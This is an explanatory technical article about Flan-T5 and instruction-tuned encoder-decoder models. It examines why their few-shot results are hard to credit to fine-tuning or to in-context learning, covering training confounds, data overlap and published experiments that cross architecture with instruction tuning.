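# Flan-T5 and other instruction-tuned encoder-decoder models: can their instruction following be credited to fine-tuning or to in-context learning?

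## How Flan-T5 is made, and the two methods it is used to compare

Flan-T5 is a language model that Google released in October 2022. A user gives it a written instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence or to judge whether one statement follows from another, and the model writes an answer. It often does well on tasks that its training data did not include.

When Flan-T5 gets an unfamiliar task right, the credit could belong to its earlier training, to fine-tuning or to in-context learning. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have already gone through three rounds of training: filling gaps in web text, continuing web text, and supervised practice on some 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. Whoever poses the new task may also have trained the model further on solved examples of that task (fine-tuning) or put a few solved examples into the prompt (in-context learning).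 Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared these two methods on other models and left out Flan-T5 because its supervised practice on instructions makes the credit hard to assign.

### Two stacks or one

Flan-T5 takes its design from T5, which Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). T5 is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network represents each token as a vector. Its basic operation, self-attention, recomputes each vector as a weighted average of vectors in the sequence, so that each token's representation depends on the tokens around it.

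T5 has two stacks of such layers, an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, every input token can attend to every other, before or after it. The decoder then generates the output one token at a time. At each step it attends to the tokens it has generated so far and, through additional layers called cross-attention, to the encoder's output vectors.

A decoder-only model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, has no encoder. It processes the prompt and answer as a single sequence, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, explains that a mask sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which brings their weight in the average to zero. The opening words of a prompt are therefore represented without any influence from the words that follow. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture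 and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, consider this representation of the prompt inherently weaker, but the architecture simpler and better suited to plain next-word prediction.

The non-causal decoder is a compromise that keeps a single stack but removes the causal mask over the prompt. It is less common than the other two designs, but it is useful in experiments because, like T5, it reads the input in both directions, but it does so without a separate encoder. Experimenters can therefore study these two properties separately.

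Size complicates any comparison between encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes only the input and the decoder only the output. As Wang and colleagues point out, such a model therefore needs about as much computation as a decoder-only model with half as many weights. Researchers can match the two types of model in memory or in computation, but not in both.

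### From filling gaps to continuing text

T5's pretraining task is span corruption. It randomly drops 15 percent of the tokens in a passage and replaces each unbroken run of missing tokens with a marker called a sentinel. Raffel and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." If "for", "inviting" and "last" are dropped, the encoder receives "Thank you", a first marker, "me to your party", a second marker, and "week". The decoder has to write the first marker followed by "for inviting", the second marker followed by "last", and a closing marker. Leaving out the rest of the sentence saves computation.

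Decoder-only models, by contrast, are usually pretrained to predict the next token from everything before it. This makes them easy to prompt, because the prompt is the start of a document and the answer is its continuation. People who write prompts for these models therefore lay out the task as text that would naturally end in the answer, such as a passage, then "Question:" and a question, then "Answer:".

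A T5 model trained only on span corruption has not been trained to do this. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) point out in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that such a model has never received input without markers or had to output ordinary text, since every training target began with a marker. Fine-tuning easily removes the tendency to output markers because it changes the decoder's weights. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and Lester and colleagues suspected that it could not override this tendency.

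Their experiments largely support this, though they used a "soft prompt" rather than a written one. They froze all of T5's weights and trained only this prompt, a short sequence of artificial token vectors placed in front of the input, on the eight English-language tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark. Only two of the five model sizes worked well after span corruption alone. On many tasks the middle sizes scored 0 percent because they never learned to output a valid label, usually copying part of the input or writing nothing. Adding a marker to the front of the desired answers, to make them look like pretraining targets, helped little. The largest model, with 11 billion weights, still gave strong results. Since an optimiser had tuned these prompts to the task, an ordinary written prompt would probably have done no better on the sizes that failed.

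The remedy was a second round of pretraining, called language-modelling adaptation, in which the encoder receives the beginning of a natural passage and the decoder has to write the rest. This stage uses only unlabelled text and includes no tasks. Lester and colleagues found that the gains kept growing up to 100,000 steps, or 10 percent of the original pretraining length, and concluded that switching objectives is not trivial. Flan-T5 starts from the resulting model, T5-LM.

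The strongest of the original T5 models had supervised tasks mixed into their pretraining. Lester and colleagues built T5-LM from T5.1.1, a revised release whose pretraining contains no supervised data. T5-LM is therefore a base model in the strict sense, and Flan-T5 learned from labelled examples only in its later fine-tuning.

Lester and colleagues also tried their adapted T5 models on the written prompts used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 decoder-only model, which had made prompting with examples popular. The T5 models performed far worse than GPT-3 models of comparable size. The paper reports this only in a footnote, which suggests that different pretraining data, a different architecture and T5's shorter training sequences may be responsible, but the trial does not show which of these mattered.

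Continuing text is a different skill from following an instruction, and decoder-only models also lack the second skill until they are trained for it. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave LaMDA-PT, a decoder-only base model with 137 billion weights, the sentence "The dog runs." and asked for a French translation. The model wrote "The dog runs after the cat", which is a reasonable continuation but not a translation. With prompts of this sort, it scored near zero on most tasks that call for written output.

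### The Flan 2022 stage

Wei and colleagues used instruction tuning, which is supervised training on many datasets at once, with each example rewritten as an instruction and its correct response. They converted 62 existing datasets this way, writing ten instruction templates for each, and called the resulting model FLAN. Their aim was to make the model respond properly to instructions for tasks outside those datasets.

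Flan-T5 comes from a larger version of the same procedure, which Hyung Won Chung and colleagues first used in 2022. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) published the data and analyzed the parts of the recipe in *The Flan Collection*. They count 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples, although they give 1,873 tasks in one passage. Both task counts are approximate, since researchers disagree about what counts as one task, and Longpre and colleagues call such counts estimates.

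The tasks come mostly from three earlier collections. Wei and colleagues' Flan 2021, together with some new dialogue and programming tasks, makes up 46 percent of the training mixture. The Public Pool of Prompts (P3) supplies 28 percent, and Super-Natural Instructions, which has more than 1,500 tasks, supplies 25 percent. Longpre and colleagues set these weights partly by leaving out one source at a time and partly by what they call practitioner's intuition. The rest of the mixture is a comparatively small set of chain-of-thought examples, whose target answers include a written, step-by-step explanation.

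Some tasks also use input inversion, in which the model receives the answer from a question-answer pair and has to produce the question. The older collections already contained inverted tasks, and Longpre and colleagues added more for the dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data, with three inverted examples for every ten regular ones.

The format of the prompts matters more for the present question than their number. Most earlier collections used one format throughout. Flan 2022 mixes three:

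- zero-shot prompts, which contain an instruction and the item to solve;
- few-shot prompts, which also contain two, three or five demonstrations, meaning worked pairs of input and output;
- chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for the reasoning along with the answer, with or without demonstrations.

The templates also differ in smaller ways, such as whether the instruction comes before or after the demonstrations, which separators they use, and whether multiple-choice items list their options. Flan-T5 was repeatedly trained on prompts that contained demonstrations. When somebody later gives it a few-shot prompt, the examples may be new, but its supervised training included the format. Longpre and colleagues found that each main component of the training recipe raises some of the scores.

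Researchers also differ in what they count as an unfamiliar task. Longpre and colleagues distinguish held-in tests, whose tasks are in the training mixture, from held-out ones. Their held-out tests are MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which an earlier Google model scored below human raters. To keep MMLU out of training, they removed its tasks from the Super-Natural Instructions data. Wei and colleagues had applied a stricter rule. Before testing their model on any entailment dataset, they removed all entailment and paraphrase datasets from its training. Passing under this rule shows that a model can handle a new type of task, whereas a model that passes under the looser rule may have been trained on tasks closely related to the test.

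### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

Both methods start with the same trained model and the same small set of solved examples of one target task. The model has weights θ, and the examples form the set D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where each x is an input and each y its correct output. A model with weights θ assigns probability p(y | x; θ) to output y after input x.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. An optimiser starts at θ and adjusts it, step by step, to make the correct outputs in D more probable. It ends at new weights θ′, and the model answers a new input x according to

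p(y | x; θ′).

The examples have done their work and can go. What remains of them is the difference between θ and θ′.

In-context learning leaves θ as it is and places the examples in front of the new input:

p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x; θ).

With in-context learning, the adaptation lasts only as long as the prompt. The model has to process all of D again for every new question, and D has to fit into the length of text that the model accepts. Mosbach and colleagues found that 32 randomly chosen examples from one entailment dataset were too many for OPT, a family of decoder-only models that accept 2,048 tokens. Their main comparison uses 16 examples, either putting all of them in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on them for 40 passes.

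To make the two conditions resemble each other, Mosbach and colleagues chose a particular kind of fine-tuning. The conventional kind puts a new output layer with random initial weights on top of the model and trains it to pick a class. Pattern-based fine-tuning keeps the model's own word-predicting layer. It needs a pattern, a template that turns an input into a piece of text, and a verbalizer, a table that assigns a word to each label. With P for the pattern and v for the verbalizer, training minimises

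−Σ log p(v(yᵢ) | P(xᵢ); θ),

summed over the examples in D. A few-shot prompt uses a pattern and a verbalizer as well, so that both methods can pose the question in words and read the answer off the same two words, "Yes" and "No". T5 has worked in much this way from the start. Raffel and colleagues turned every task into text in and text out, and their model writes the name of the label.

The example below shows the forms applied to natural language inference, also called entailment, in which the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) gives the usual three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with it, and neutral if neither holds. The item comes from Raffel and colleagues, simplified to a yes-or-no question. The demonstration about the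 shop is invented.

| Form | Input | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (zero-shot) | Premise: I hate pigeons. Hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | Yes | Stay at θ |
| Few-shot prompt | Premise: The shop closed at noon. Hypothesis: The shop was open all evening. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? No. *Then the pigeon item, worded as above, without its answer.* | Yes | Stay at θ |
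| Fine-tuning pair | I hate pigeons. Question: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. Yes or No? | Yes, supplied as the target | Move towards θ′ |

In the original T5, the input for this item began with "mnli", the name of the dataset, and the target was the word "entailment". A tag like "mnli" is useful only to a model trained on it, and Wei and colleagues note that it would not work zero-shot. An instruction is meant to work even for a model that was not trained on the dataset.

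The two architectures also process a few-shot prompt differently. A decoder-only model processes the demonstrations, their answers and the new answer as one sequence, so the new answer continues a series of earlier ones. In Flan-T5, the encoder processes the whole prompt, including the demonstrations' answers, and the decoder generates only the new answer.

In the same notation, let θ₀ be the weights of T5-LM. Instruction tuning updates these weights by supervised training, as fine-tuning does, but on well over a thousand tasks instead of one. The result is θ₁, the weights of Flan-T5. Fine-tuning Flan-T5 changes θ₁ to θ₁′, while prompting it conditions θ₁ on the demonstrations. Prompting leaves θ₁ fixed, but the target task may already have helped to shape θ₁ during instruction tuning. Entailment is one example, since four of the eight held-in tests that Longpre and colleagues use are entailment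 datasets.

### The family, past and present

Flan-T5 had two close predecessors, T0 and Tk-Instruct. T0 appeared in October 2021 and was trained on 62 tasks from P3, using only zero-shot prompts. Tk-Instruct followed in April 2022 and was trained on 1,556 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, using prompts with and without demonstrations. All three models start from T5-LM, although Tk-Instruct also has a version built on the multilingual mT5. When two of these models have the same size and starting weights, a difference between their scores must come from the instruction tuning, whether from its tasks, its formats or the details of training.

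The architecture has since become a minority choice. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) classifies most new open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, as decoder-only. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes encoder-decoder models as still useful for structured transformations, where input and output are clearly separate, but largely displaced for general purposes. According to Dikaios and colleagues, encoder-decoder models remain mostly confined to the T5 family. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that turn structured data into prose, and the only two encoder-decoder models it includes are T5 and a new relative, T5Gemma 2.

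Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, built this relative from Gemma 3, a decoder-only model from Google. They used Gemma 3's weights to initialise both an encoder and a decoder, then continued pretraining on about 2 trillion tokens. The training objective was UL2, a mixture of gap-filling tasks that ranges from short gaps to a single gap covering three quarters of the text. The models come in three sizes, the largest with nominally 4 billion weights in each of the encoder and the decoder. The released models have had no instruction tuning, so an experimenter can study them as base models, but unlike T5-LM they were initialised from a decoder-only model.

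Zhang and colleagues also tuned the T5Gemma 2 models lightly on instructions, for illustration. On BIG-Bench Hard, the largest T5Gemma 2 scored below the corresponding Gemma 3 before tuning, at 43.7 against 50.9, and above it afterwards, at 75.0 against 71.7. At the next size down, the two models were nearly level before tuning, at 28.5 and 28.3, but T5Gemma 2 was well ahead afterwards, at 59.2 against 36.3. These results don't establish that encoder-decoder models gain more from instruction tuning, because the tuning procedures differed, with reinforcement learning used only for Gemma 3, and the encoder-decoder models have roughly twice the weights outside the word embeddings.

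## Why a Flan-T5 score cannot be credited to one method

Mosbach and colleagues explain why they left out Flan-T5 in a short paragraph on the limits of their study. They wanted to compare fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same pretrained model. Most earlier studies had compared prompting on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with fine-tuning on models several hundred times smaller. Size alone might therefore have explained why prompting seemed to generalise better. Their reasoning about Flan-T5 runs as follows:

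1. A fair comparison needs one pretrained model that works with both methods.
2. T5 without instruction tuning responds poorly to prompts.
3. Flan-T5 responds well, but only because of additional supervised training on instructions.
4. A Flan-T5 score therefore reflects that training as well as the method under test, whichever method that is.

They conclude that it is "challenging" to attribute generalisation to either method, which is weaker than saying it is impossible. They say this applies to failures to generalise as well as successes. For their own experiments, they chose decoder-only models pretrained only on language modelling.

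### Does untuned T5 respond poorly to prompts?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that untuned T5 cannot make good use of a prompt. If T5-LM could, researchers could run the comparison on it instead of Flan-T5.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) provides some support for this claim. It introduces T0, an instruction-tuned relative of Flan-T5, and compares it with T5-LM, the same model before instruction tuning, at 11 billion weights. On RTE, an entailment dataset with two possible answers, median accuracy across ten prompts rose from 51.8 percent, about what guessing would give, to 81.2 percent. On StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a short story, the median rose from 48.9 to 94.7 percent.

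These tests contained no demonstrations, so they show that T5-LM responds poorly to instructions but not how much it would gain from worked examples. Mosbach and colleagues exclude encoder-only models for weak in-context learning, but for T5 they discuss how well it responds to instructions. Their comparison needs only in-context learning, which a model can have without following instructions. LaMDA-PT, the decoder-only base model that continued "The dog runs" instead of translating it, is an example. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, Wei and colleagues found that it scored 51.0 percent without demonstrations and 92.3 percent with five.

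Decoder-only models can also score near chance on RTE, so that result does not set T5-LM apart. When Webson and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same ten prompts, nine of them produced roughly random guessing, with a median accuracy of 53.0 percent. The gap is much larger on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the next word of a passage. T5-LM scored 6.2 percent, against 72.5 percent for a GPT-3 model of similar size, although GPT-3's developers estimate that 57 percent of the test examples were in its training data. The claim about untuned T5 is therefore plausible, but it depends on the task and the prompt, and a better prompt format could weaken it.

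### Extra training and a practised format

Instruction tuning introduces three confounds, factors that vary together with the one under study so that their effects cannot be told apart.

The most general reason is extra training. A researcher who fine-tunes or prompts Flan-T5 starts from θ₁, the weights that instruction tuning produced. Prompting doesn't update these weights, but its results still benefit from the many updates made in earlier training.

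An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They trained soft prompts, which are short sequences of artificial token vectors, on 32 RTE examples. LaMDA-PT scored 52.4 percent and FLAN, its instruction-tuned version, scored 83.0 percent, even though they had kept all entailment and paraphrase datasets out of FLAN's tuning. The method and the number of examples were the same, so the 30-point difference came from the starting weights. FLAN already averaged 78.3 percent on RTE with a plain written instruction, so most of its 83.0 percent cannot be credited to the 32 examples. With the full RTE training set the gap narrowed, with LaMDA-PT at 82.0 percent and FLAN at 91.7 percent. Earlier tuning therefore matters most when there are few examples, which is also the setting that Mosbach and colleagues study.

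The next confound is that Flan-T5 was tuned partly on few-shot prompts. This tuning directly raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after a set of demonstrations, and in-context learning depends on that probability. If demonstrations later improve Flan-T5's score on a new task, the improvement counts as in-context learning, but supervised weight updates may have produced the model's ability to use the demonstrations.

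Researchers can tune a model on instructions or demonstrations alone. T0's tuning used instructions without demonstrations. MetaICL, a GPT-2-based model that Longpre and colleagues include in their survey of tuning collections, learned from demonstrations without instructions. The number of demonstrations also matters. Mosbach and colleagues mainly use 16, but Flan-T5's tuning prompts contained at most five, so its tuning on demonstrations might help less in their setting than in a test with fewer demonstrations.

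### Overlap with the test data

The remaining confound is overlap between the tuning tasks and the test tasks. Mosbach and colleagues take their examples from MNLI and RTE, which cover entailment, and QQP, which covers whether two questions mean the same thing. They test generalisation on HANS and PAWS-QQP, which are designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. The table compares these five datasets with the training lists for FLAN and T0.

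| Dataset | Use in the comparison | In FLAN's 2021 list? | In T0's training list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Entailment examples | Yes | No |
| RTE | Entailment examples | Yes | No, used only for testing |
| QQP | Paraphrase examples | Yes | Yes |
| PAWS-QQP | Paraphrase, out-of-distribution test | No, but its relative PAWS Wiki is | No, but another PAWS dataset is |
| HANS | Entailment, out-of-distribution test | No | No |

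All three sources of examples are in the 2021 collection, which is part of Flan-T5's training data. Longpre and colleagues also name RTE among the datasets that Flan-T5 trained on. HANS is not in the 2021 collection, but Flan-T5 may still have trained on it, because the 2022 collection added many more tasks.

For RTE, the overlap probably extends to individual examples. Wei and colleagues trained on 2,290 of the 2,490 examples in RTE's training set. If Flan-T5's tuning kept that split, about 15 of 16 demonstrations chosen at random from that set would be examples the model had already trained on. Neither fine-tuning nor prompting would then introduce the model to a new task.

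The out-of-distribution tests are also less independent than the table might suggest. "The judge thanked the senator" does not entail "The senator thanked the judge", although the two sentences contain the same words. The part of HANS that Mosbach and colleagues use tests whether such pairs mislead a model. PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) uses similar pairs to test paraphrase detection. A model trained on PAWS Wiki may have learned to take account of word order, which could help it on HANS even if it has never trained on a HANS example. If Flan-T5 then did well on HANS after fine-tuning on 16 MNLI examples, the reason might be its earlier training on PAWS Wiki.

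Earlier training could also hurt performance. Mosbach and colleagues cite work in which a much smaller model relied more on such shortcuts as it was fine-tuned on more examples. If Flan-T5 failed on HANS, the cause might be its 16 new examples or the many MNLI examples in its instruction tuning, so the attribution problem applies to failures too.

Unlike Wei and colleagues, Webson and colleagues kept paraphrase datasets in the training data of a model they tested on entailment. They argue that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both. One of them checked RTE and another entailment dataset by hand and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. They also cite a result in which training on QQP before RTE reduced accuracy on RTE. These are good reasons to treat QQP and RTE as different tasks, but training on PAWS could still help on HANS, because PAWS includes sentence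 pairs that share many words but are not paraphrases, and HANS includes pairs that share many words but are not entailed.

Removing related datasets may not remove similar questions either. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering datasets may contain entailment questions and that inspecting every dataset would be impractical. For example, Wei and colleagues' RTE prompt uses the words "can we conclude that" to ask whether a statement is true, and their prompt for BoolQ, a reading-comprehension dataset, uses almost the same words. When they remove the entailment datasets from the training mixture, BoolQ remains, so the model is still trained to answer questions in this form.

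Using T0 for the entailment comparison would avoid part of the problem. Its training included neither entailment datasets nor demonstrations, so the test would overlap less with the training data, and the few-shot format would be new to the model. T0's extra supervised training would still confound the comparison.

### Dividing the credit

With suitable models, researchers can measure how much instruction tuning and demonstrations each contribute. They need four scores on the same test: s₀₀ for the untuned model without demonstrations, s₁₀ with tuning only, s₀₁ with demonstrations only, and s₁₁ with both.

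The main effect of a factor is the average improvement it brings, taken over the cases with and without the other factor. For tuning (T) and demonstrations (D), the main effects are

M_T = ½[(s₁₀ − s₀₀) + (s₁₁ − s₀₁)]

M_D = ½[(s₀₁ − s₀₀) + (s₁₁ − s₁₀)].

The interaction is the amount by which tuning changes the effect of demonstrations:

I = (s₁₁ − s₁₀) − (s₀₁ − s₀₀).

The two main effects, M_T and M_D, always add up to the total improvement, s₁₁ − s₀₀, but how much credit each method gets depends on how the interaction, I, is divided. If the researcher adds tuning first, tuning gets credit for s₁₀ − s₀₀. If demonstrations come first, tuning gets credit for s₁₁ − s₀₁ instead. These two amounts differ by exactly I, so the division of credit is unique only when the interaction is zero. M_T and M_D split the interaction equally, which is a reasonable convention, but other divisions are also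 consistent with the four scores.

Two invented models show what goes wrong when one score is missing. All the numbers are made up and represent percentages or percentage points.

| | Invented model A | Invented model B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no demonstrations (s₀₀) | 50 | 50 |
| Tuned, no demonstrations (s₁₀) | 70 | 70 |
| Untuned, with demonstrations (s₀₁) | 50 | 75 |
| Tuned, with demonstrations (s₁₁) | 80 | 80 |
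| Main effect of tuning (M_T) | 25 | 12.5 |
| Main effect of demonstrations (M_D) | 5 | 17.5 |
| Interaction (I) | 10 | −15 |

After tuning, both models score 70 without demonstrations and 80 with them. Their untuned zero-shot scores are also the same, so only their untuned few-shot scores differ. Without tuning, demonstrations don't help model A but give model B most of its improvement. For Flan-T5, the missing score is that of T5-LM with demonstrations.

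The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an untuned model scores 50 percent, either factor alone raises the score to 80, and both together raise it to 94.1. In percentage points, the interaction is −15.9, so the two factors appear to interfere with each other. In odds (correct answers per wrong one), the scores are 1, 4, 4 and 16. Each factor multiplies the odds by four whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero on a logarithmic scale. Part of a negative interaction in accuracy may therefore arise because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

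### What "attributed to" can mean

Sometimes "the result is attributed to tuning" means that the result would not have occurred without tuning. In this sense, a result can be attributed to several factors at once. The invented model A needs both tuning and demonstrations to reach 75 percent accuracy, while model B can reach it without tuning.

The phrase can also refer to the amount that tuning adds. The four scores can be used to estimate this amount, though the interaction complicates the estimate. This meaning is probably closest to what Mosbach and colleagues have in mind, because they compare methods by differences in accuracy. They already assume that T5 needs tuning to give good results when prompted.

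Even a complete set of four scores can't show how Flan-T5 produces its answers. The model may work out the task from the pairs of inputs and labels in its prompt, or the prompt may only trigger a skill from its instruction tuning, with the pairing making little difference. Both processes could lead to the same accuracy. To distinguish them, researchers would have to intervene, for example by swapping the labels in the demonstrations and checking whether the answers change. Webson and colleagues claim that training on prompts helps T0 with new tasks, but remain "agnostic as to why".

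### Starting both methods from Flan-T5

A researcher could arguably still compare fine-tuning and in-context learning fairly on an instruction-tuned model. They could take two copies of Flan-T5, fine-tune one on 16 examples and put the same 16 examples in the other's prompt. Both copies start from the same weights, so any difference in their scores, beyond chance variation, must come from the adaptation method and how the researcher applied it.

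This is correct, and for somebody who has to decide how to use Flan-T5 it is the right experiment. But the result applies to a model that has already had instruction tuning. Let F(θ) be the score after fine-tuning from weights θ, and C(θ) the score when the model with weights θ receives the examples in its prompt. The experiment measures F(θ₁) − C(θ₁). The corresponding difference for the untuned model is F(θ₀) − C(θ₀). The two are equal only if

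F(θ₁) − F(θ₀) = C(θ₁) − C(θ₀),

that is, only if instruction tuning helps both methods by the same amount.

There is little reason to expect instruction tuning to help prompting and fine-tuning equally. Practice with demonstrations mainly favours prompting. Overlap between the instruction-tuning data and the test task could make the methods look more alike than they are, since neither has much to add if the model already knows the task. Fine-tuning benefits from instruction tuning too. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on single tasks and found that Flan-T5 learned faster and reached higher scores. On some tasks, mostly those with little training data, Flan-T5 did better without single-task fine-tuning than T5 did with it. They used much larger training sets than Mosbach and colleagues, so their results don't show which method gains more when there are only 16 examples.

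### Decoder-only models have the same problem

Another objection is that the argument has nothing to do with encoders. Most chatbots run on decoder-only models that have also had instruction tuning, often followed by further training on human preferences, so their scores are just as hard to attribute to one method. Mosbach and colleagues used OPT, which has an instruction-tuned version, OPT-IML, trained on about 2,000 tasks. Their reason for excluding Flan-T5 would exclude OPT-IML as well.

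The objection is right that the cause is instruction tuning rather than architecture. In practice, though, decoder-only models more often have an untuned counterpart that can learn from demonstrations. On SST-2, for example, demonstrations raised LaMDA-PT's score by 41.3 points but raised the score of FLAN, its instruction-tuned version, by only 1.8, from 92.6 to 94.4 percent. Wei and colleagues used different prompts for the two models, so the comparison is rough, but both models have scores with and without demonstrations, and the interaction between tuning and demonstrations is clearly large and negative.

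Even so, an untuned decoder-only model isn't usable for every task. On PAWS Wiki, LaMDA-PT scored only 53.5 percent with demonstrations, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Such a model has also seen some supervised examples. Webson and colleagues point out that ordinary web text contains lists of trivia questions with their answers, which amount to training data for question answering. Mosbach and colleagues restrict the pretraining objective to language modelling, but this does not keep such lists out.

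Researchers can't replace a missing T5-LM score with one from a decoder-only model. Longpre and colleagues note that pretraining, architecture and instruction tuning could each contribute to Flan-T5's advantage over the much larger OPT-IML. Using OPT's few-shot score in place of T5-LM's would bring the same differences into the calculation.

T5-LM's weights are public, so researchers can measure its score directly. If T5-LM stays at chance with demonstrations, the four-score calculation still works and shows that demonstrations don't help the untuned model. But comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning on T5-LM would then show only that in-context learning had failed. To learn how the two methods generalise, researchers need a task and a prompt format on which T5-LM performs above chance with demonstrations.

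## Experiments that cross architecture with instruction tuning

To separate the effects of instruction tuning, architecture and pretraining data, researchers have to pretrain both kinds of model on the same text, tune both on the same tasks, and test them before and after tuning.

### Architecture and pretraining objective

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used about 830,000 chip-hours to compare an encoder-decoder, an ordinary decoder-only model and a non-causal decoder, which has a single stack but reads its prompt in both directions. For each architecture, they pretrained one model on span corruption and another on language modelling, each on 168 billion tokens of web text. They then tuned all six models on T0's training tasks.

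For the language-modelling objective, the decoder-only model learned to predict every token of a passage, while the other two learned to predict only its continuation, as T5-LM did in its adaptation stage.

To match the models in computation, Wang and colleagues gave the encoder-decoders 48 layers in total instead of 24, which meant 11 billion weights instead of 4.8 billion. If an encoder-decoder scores higher, the extra weights may be part of the reason.

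All the tests were zero-shot and came from two suites. One, from the research group EleutherAI, has about 30 datasets with one prompt each, modelled on prompts that GPT-3's developers had tuned by hand. The other, T0's own suite, has 11 datasets with several prompts each.

Before tuning, the decoder-only model pretrained on language modelling scored 44.2 percent on the EleutherAI suite, the non-causal decoder 43.5 and the encoder-decoder 39.9, where guessing would give 32.9. On T0's suite all three were within a point of chance, so only the EleutherAI scores can be used to rank them. After tuning, the encoder-decoder pretrained on span corruption did best on both suites, scoring 51.3 percent on EleutherAI's and 60.6 percent on T0's.

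Wang and colleagues also tested all six models halfway through pretraining, both before and after tuning. Those scores suggest that the pretraining objective, as well as the architecture, helps explain why encoder-decoder models appeared to benefit most from tuning. The table gives results on the EleutherAI suite.

| Architecture | Pretraining objective | Untuned, 84 billion tokens | Tuned, 84 billion tokens | Gain | Tuned, 168 billion tokens |
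|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Language modelling | 42.4 | 49.0 | 6.6 | 50.4 |
| Non-causal decoder | Language modelling | 42.2 | 46.3 | 4.1 | 48.9 |
| Encoder-decoder | Language modelling | 39.6 | 43.2 | 3.6 | 44.2 |
| Decoder-only | Span corruption | 37.8 | 45.8 | 8.0 | 47.1 |
| Non-causal decoder | Span corruption | 37.7 | 49.0 | 11.3 | 51.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption | 34.6 | 49.0 | 14.4 | 51.3 |

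The encoder-decoder gained the most of any model when pretrained with span corruption and the least when pretrained with language modelling. Some of the larger gain made up for a low starting score, since span corruption had left the model barely above chance. But after the full pretraining, it also finished 7.1 points ahead of the encoder-decoder pretrained with language modelling, so the objective made a lasting difference. The decoder-only model did worse with span corruption than with language modelling.

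Wang and colleagues also tested T5-LM, which had been trained on both objectives. It scored 39.0 on the EleutherAI suite, below their untuned decoder-only model, even though T5-LM's original pretraining had covered 7.6 times as many tokens. T0, the instruction-tuned version of T5-LM, scored 52.2.

In a smaller trial, some models went through a short adaptation stage before tuning and others did not. The tuned encoder-decoder scored 45.7 with adaptation and 45.4 without it on the EleutherAI suite, and 52.6 with it and 53.7 without it on T0's suite. Adaptation may therefore have very little effect on the tuned model's final score, even if it matters a good deal for prompting the base model, although 4 billion tokens is a small amount of adaptation.

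### All four scores for two architectures

Wang and colleagues tested without demonstrations, so their results supply only two of the four scores needed to divide credit between fine-tuning and in-context learning. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports all four. Its first author, Biao Zhang, is also first author of the T5Gemma 2 paper.

Researchers trained encoder-decoder models, called RedLLM, and decoder-only models at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion weights. Each model processed roughly 1.6 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open reproduction of the text used to train Meta's LLaMA models. The decoder-only models learned to predict all 2,048 tokens of each sequence. For RedLLM, the researchers split each sequence in half, fed the first half to the encoder and trained the decoder to predict the second, so RedLLM learned to predict only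 half as many tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on the Flan 2022 collection.

This time the researchers matched the number of weights, so the decoder-only models took about twice as much computation to train. RedLLM was not pretrained with span corruption, so it resembles Flan-T5 in architecture and tuning data but not in pretraining.

The tests cover 13 tasks, both without demonstrations and with three to eight demonstrations, most often five. The next table gives the average scores for models with 8 billion parameters, along with the main effects and interaction calculated from them with the formulas given earlier.

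| | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no demonstrations (s₀₀) | 20.04 | 31.13 |
| Tuned, no demonstrations (s₁₀) | 59.69 | 58.26 |
| Untuned, with demonstrations (s₀₁) | 35.13 | 43.37 |
| Tuned, with demonstrations (s₁₁) | 61.32 | 59.02 |
| Gain from demonstrations before tuning | 15.09 | 12.24 |
| Gain from demonstrations after tuning | 1.63 | 0.76 |
| Gain from tuning without demonstrations | 39.65 | 27.13 |
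| Gain from tuning with demonstrations | 26.19 | 15.65 |
| Main effect of tuning (M_T) | 32.92 | 21.39 |
| Main effect of demonstrations (M_D) | 8.36 | 6.50 |
| Interaction (I) | −13.46 | −11.48 |

For both architectures, demonstrations help a lot before tuning and hardly at all afterwards, so the share of the improvement credited to tuning depends heavily on whether tuning or demonstrations are counted first. The encoder-decoder improves by 41.28 points with both. Tuning accounts for 96 percent of that gain if it is counted first and 63 percent if demonstrations are counted first. For the decoder-only model, the shares are 97 and 56 percent. Testing only tuned models would therefore miss how much in-context learning helps untuned ones.

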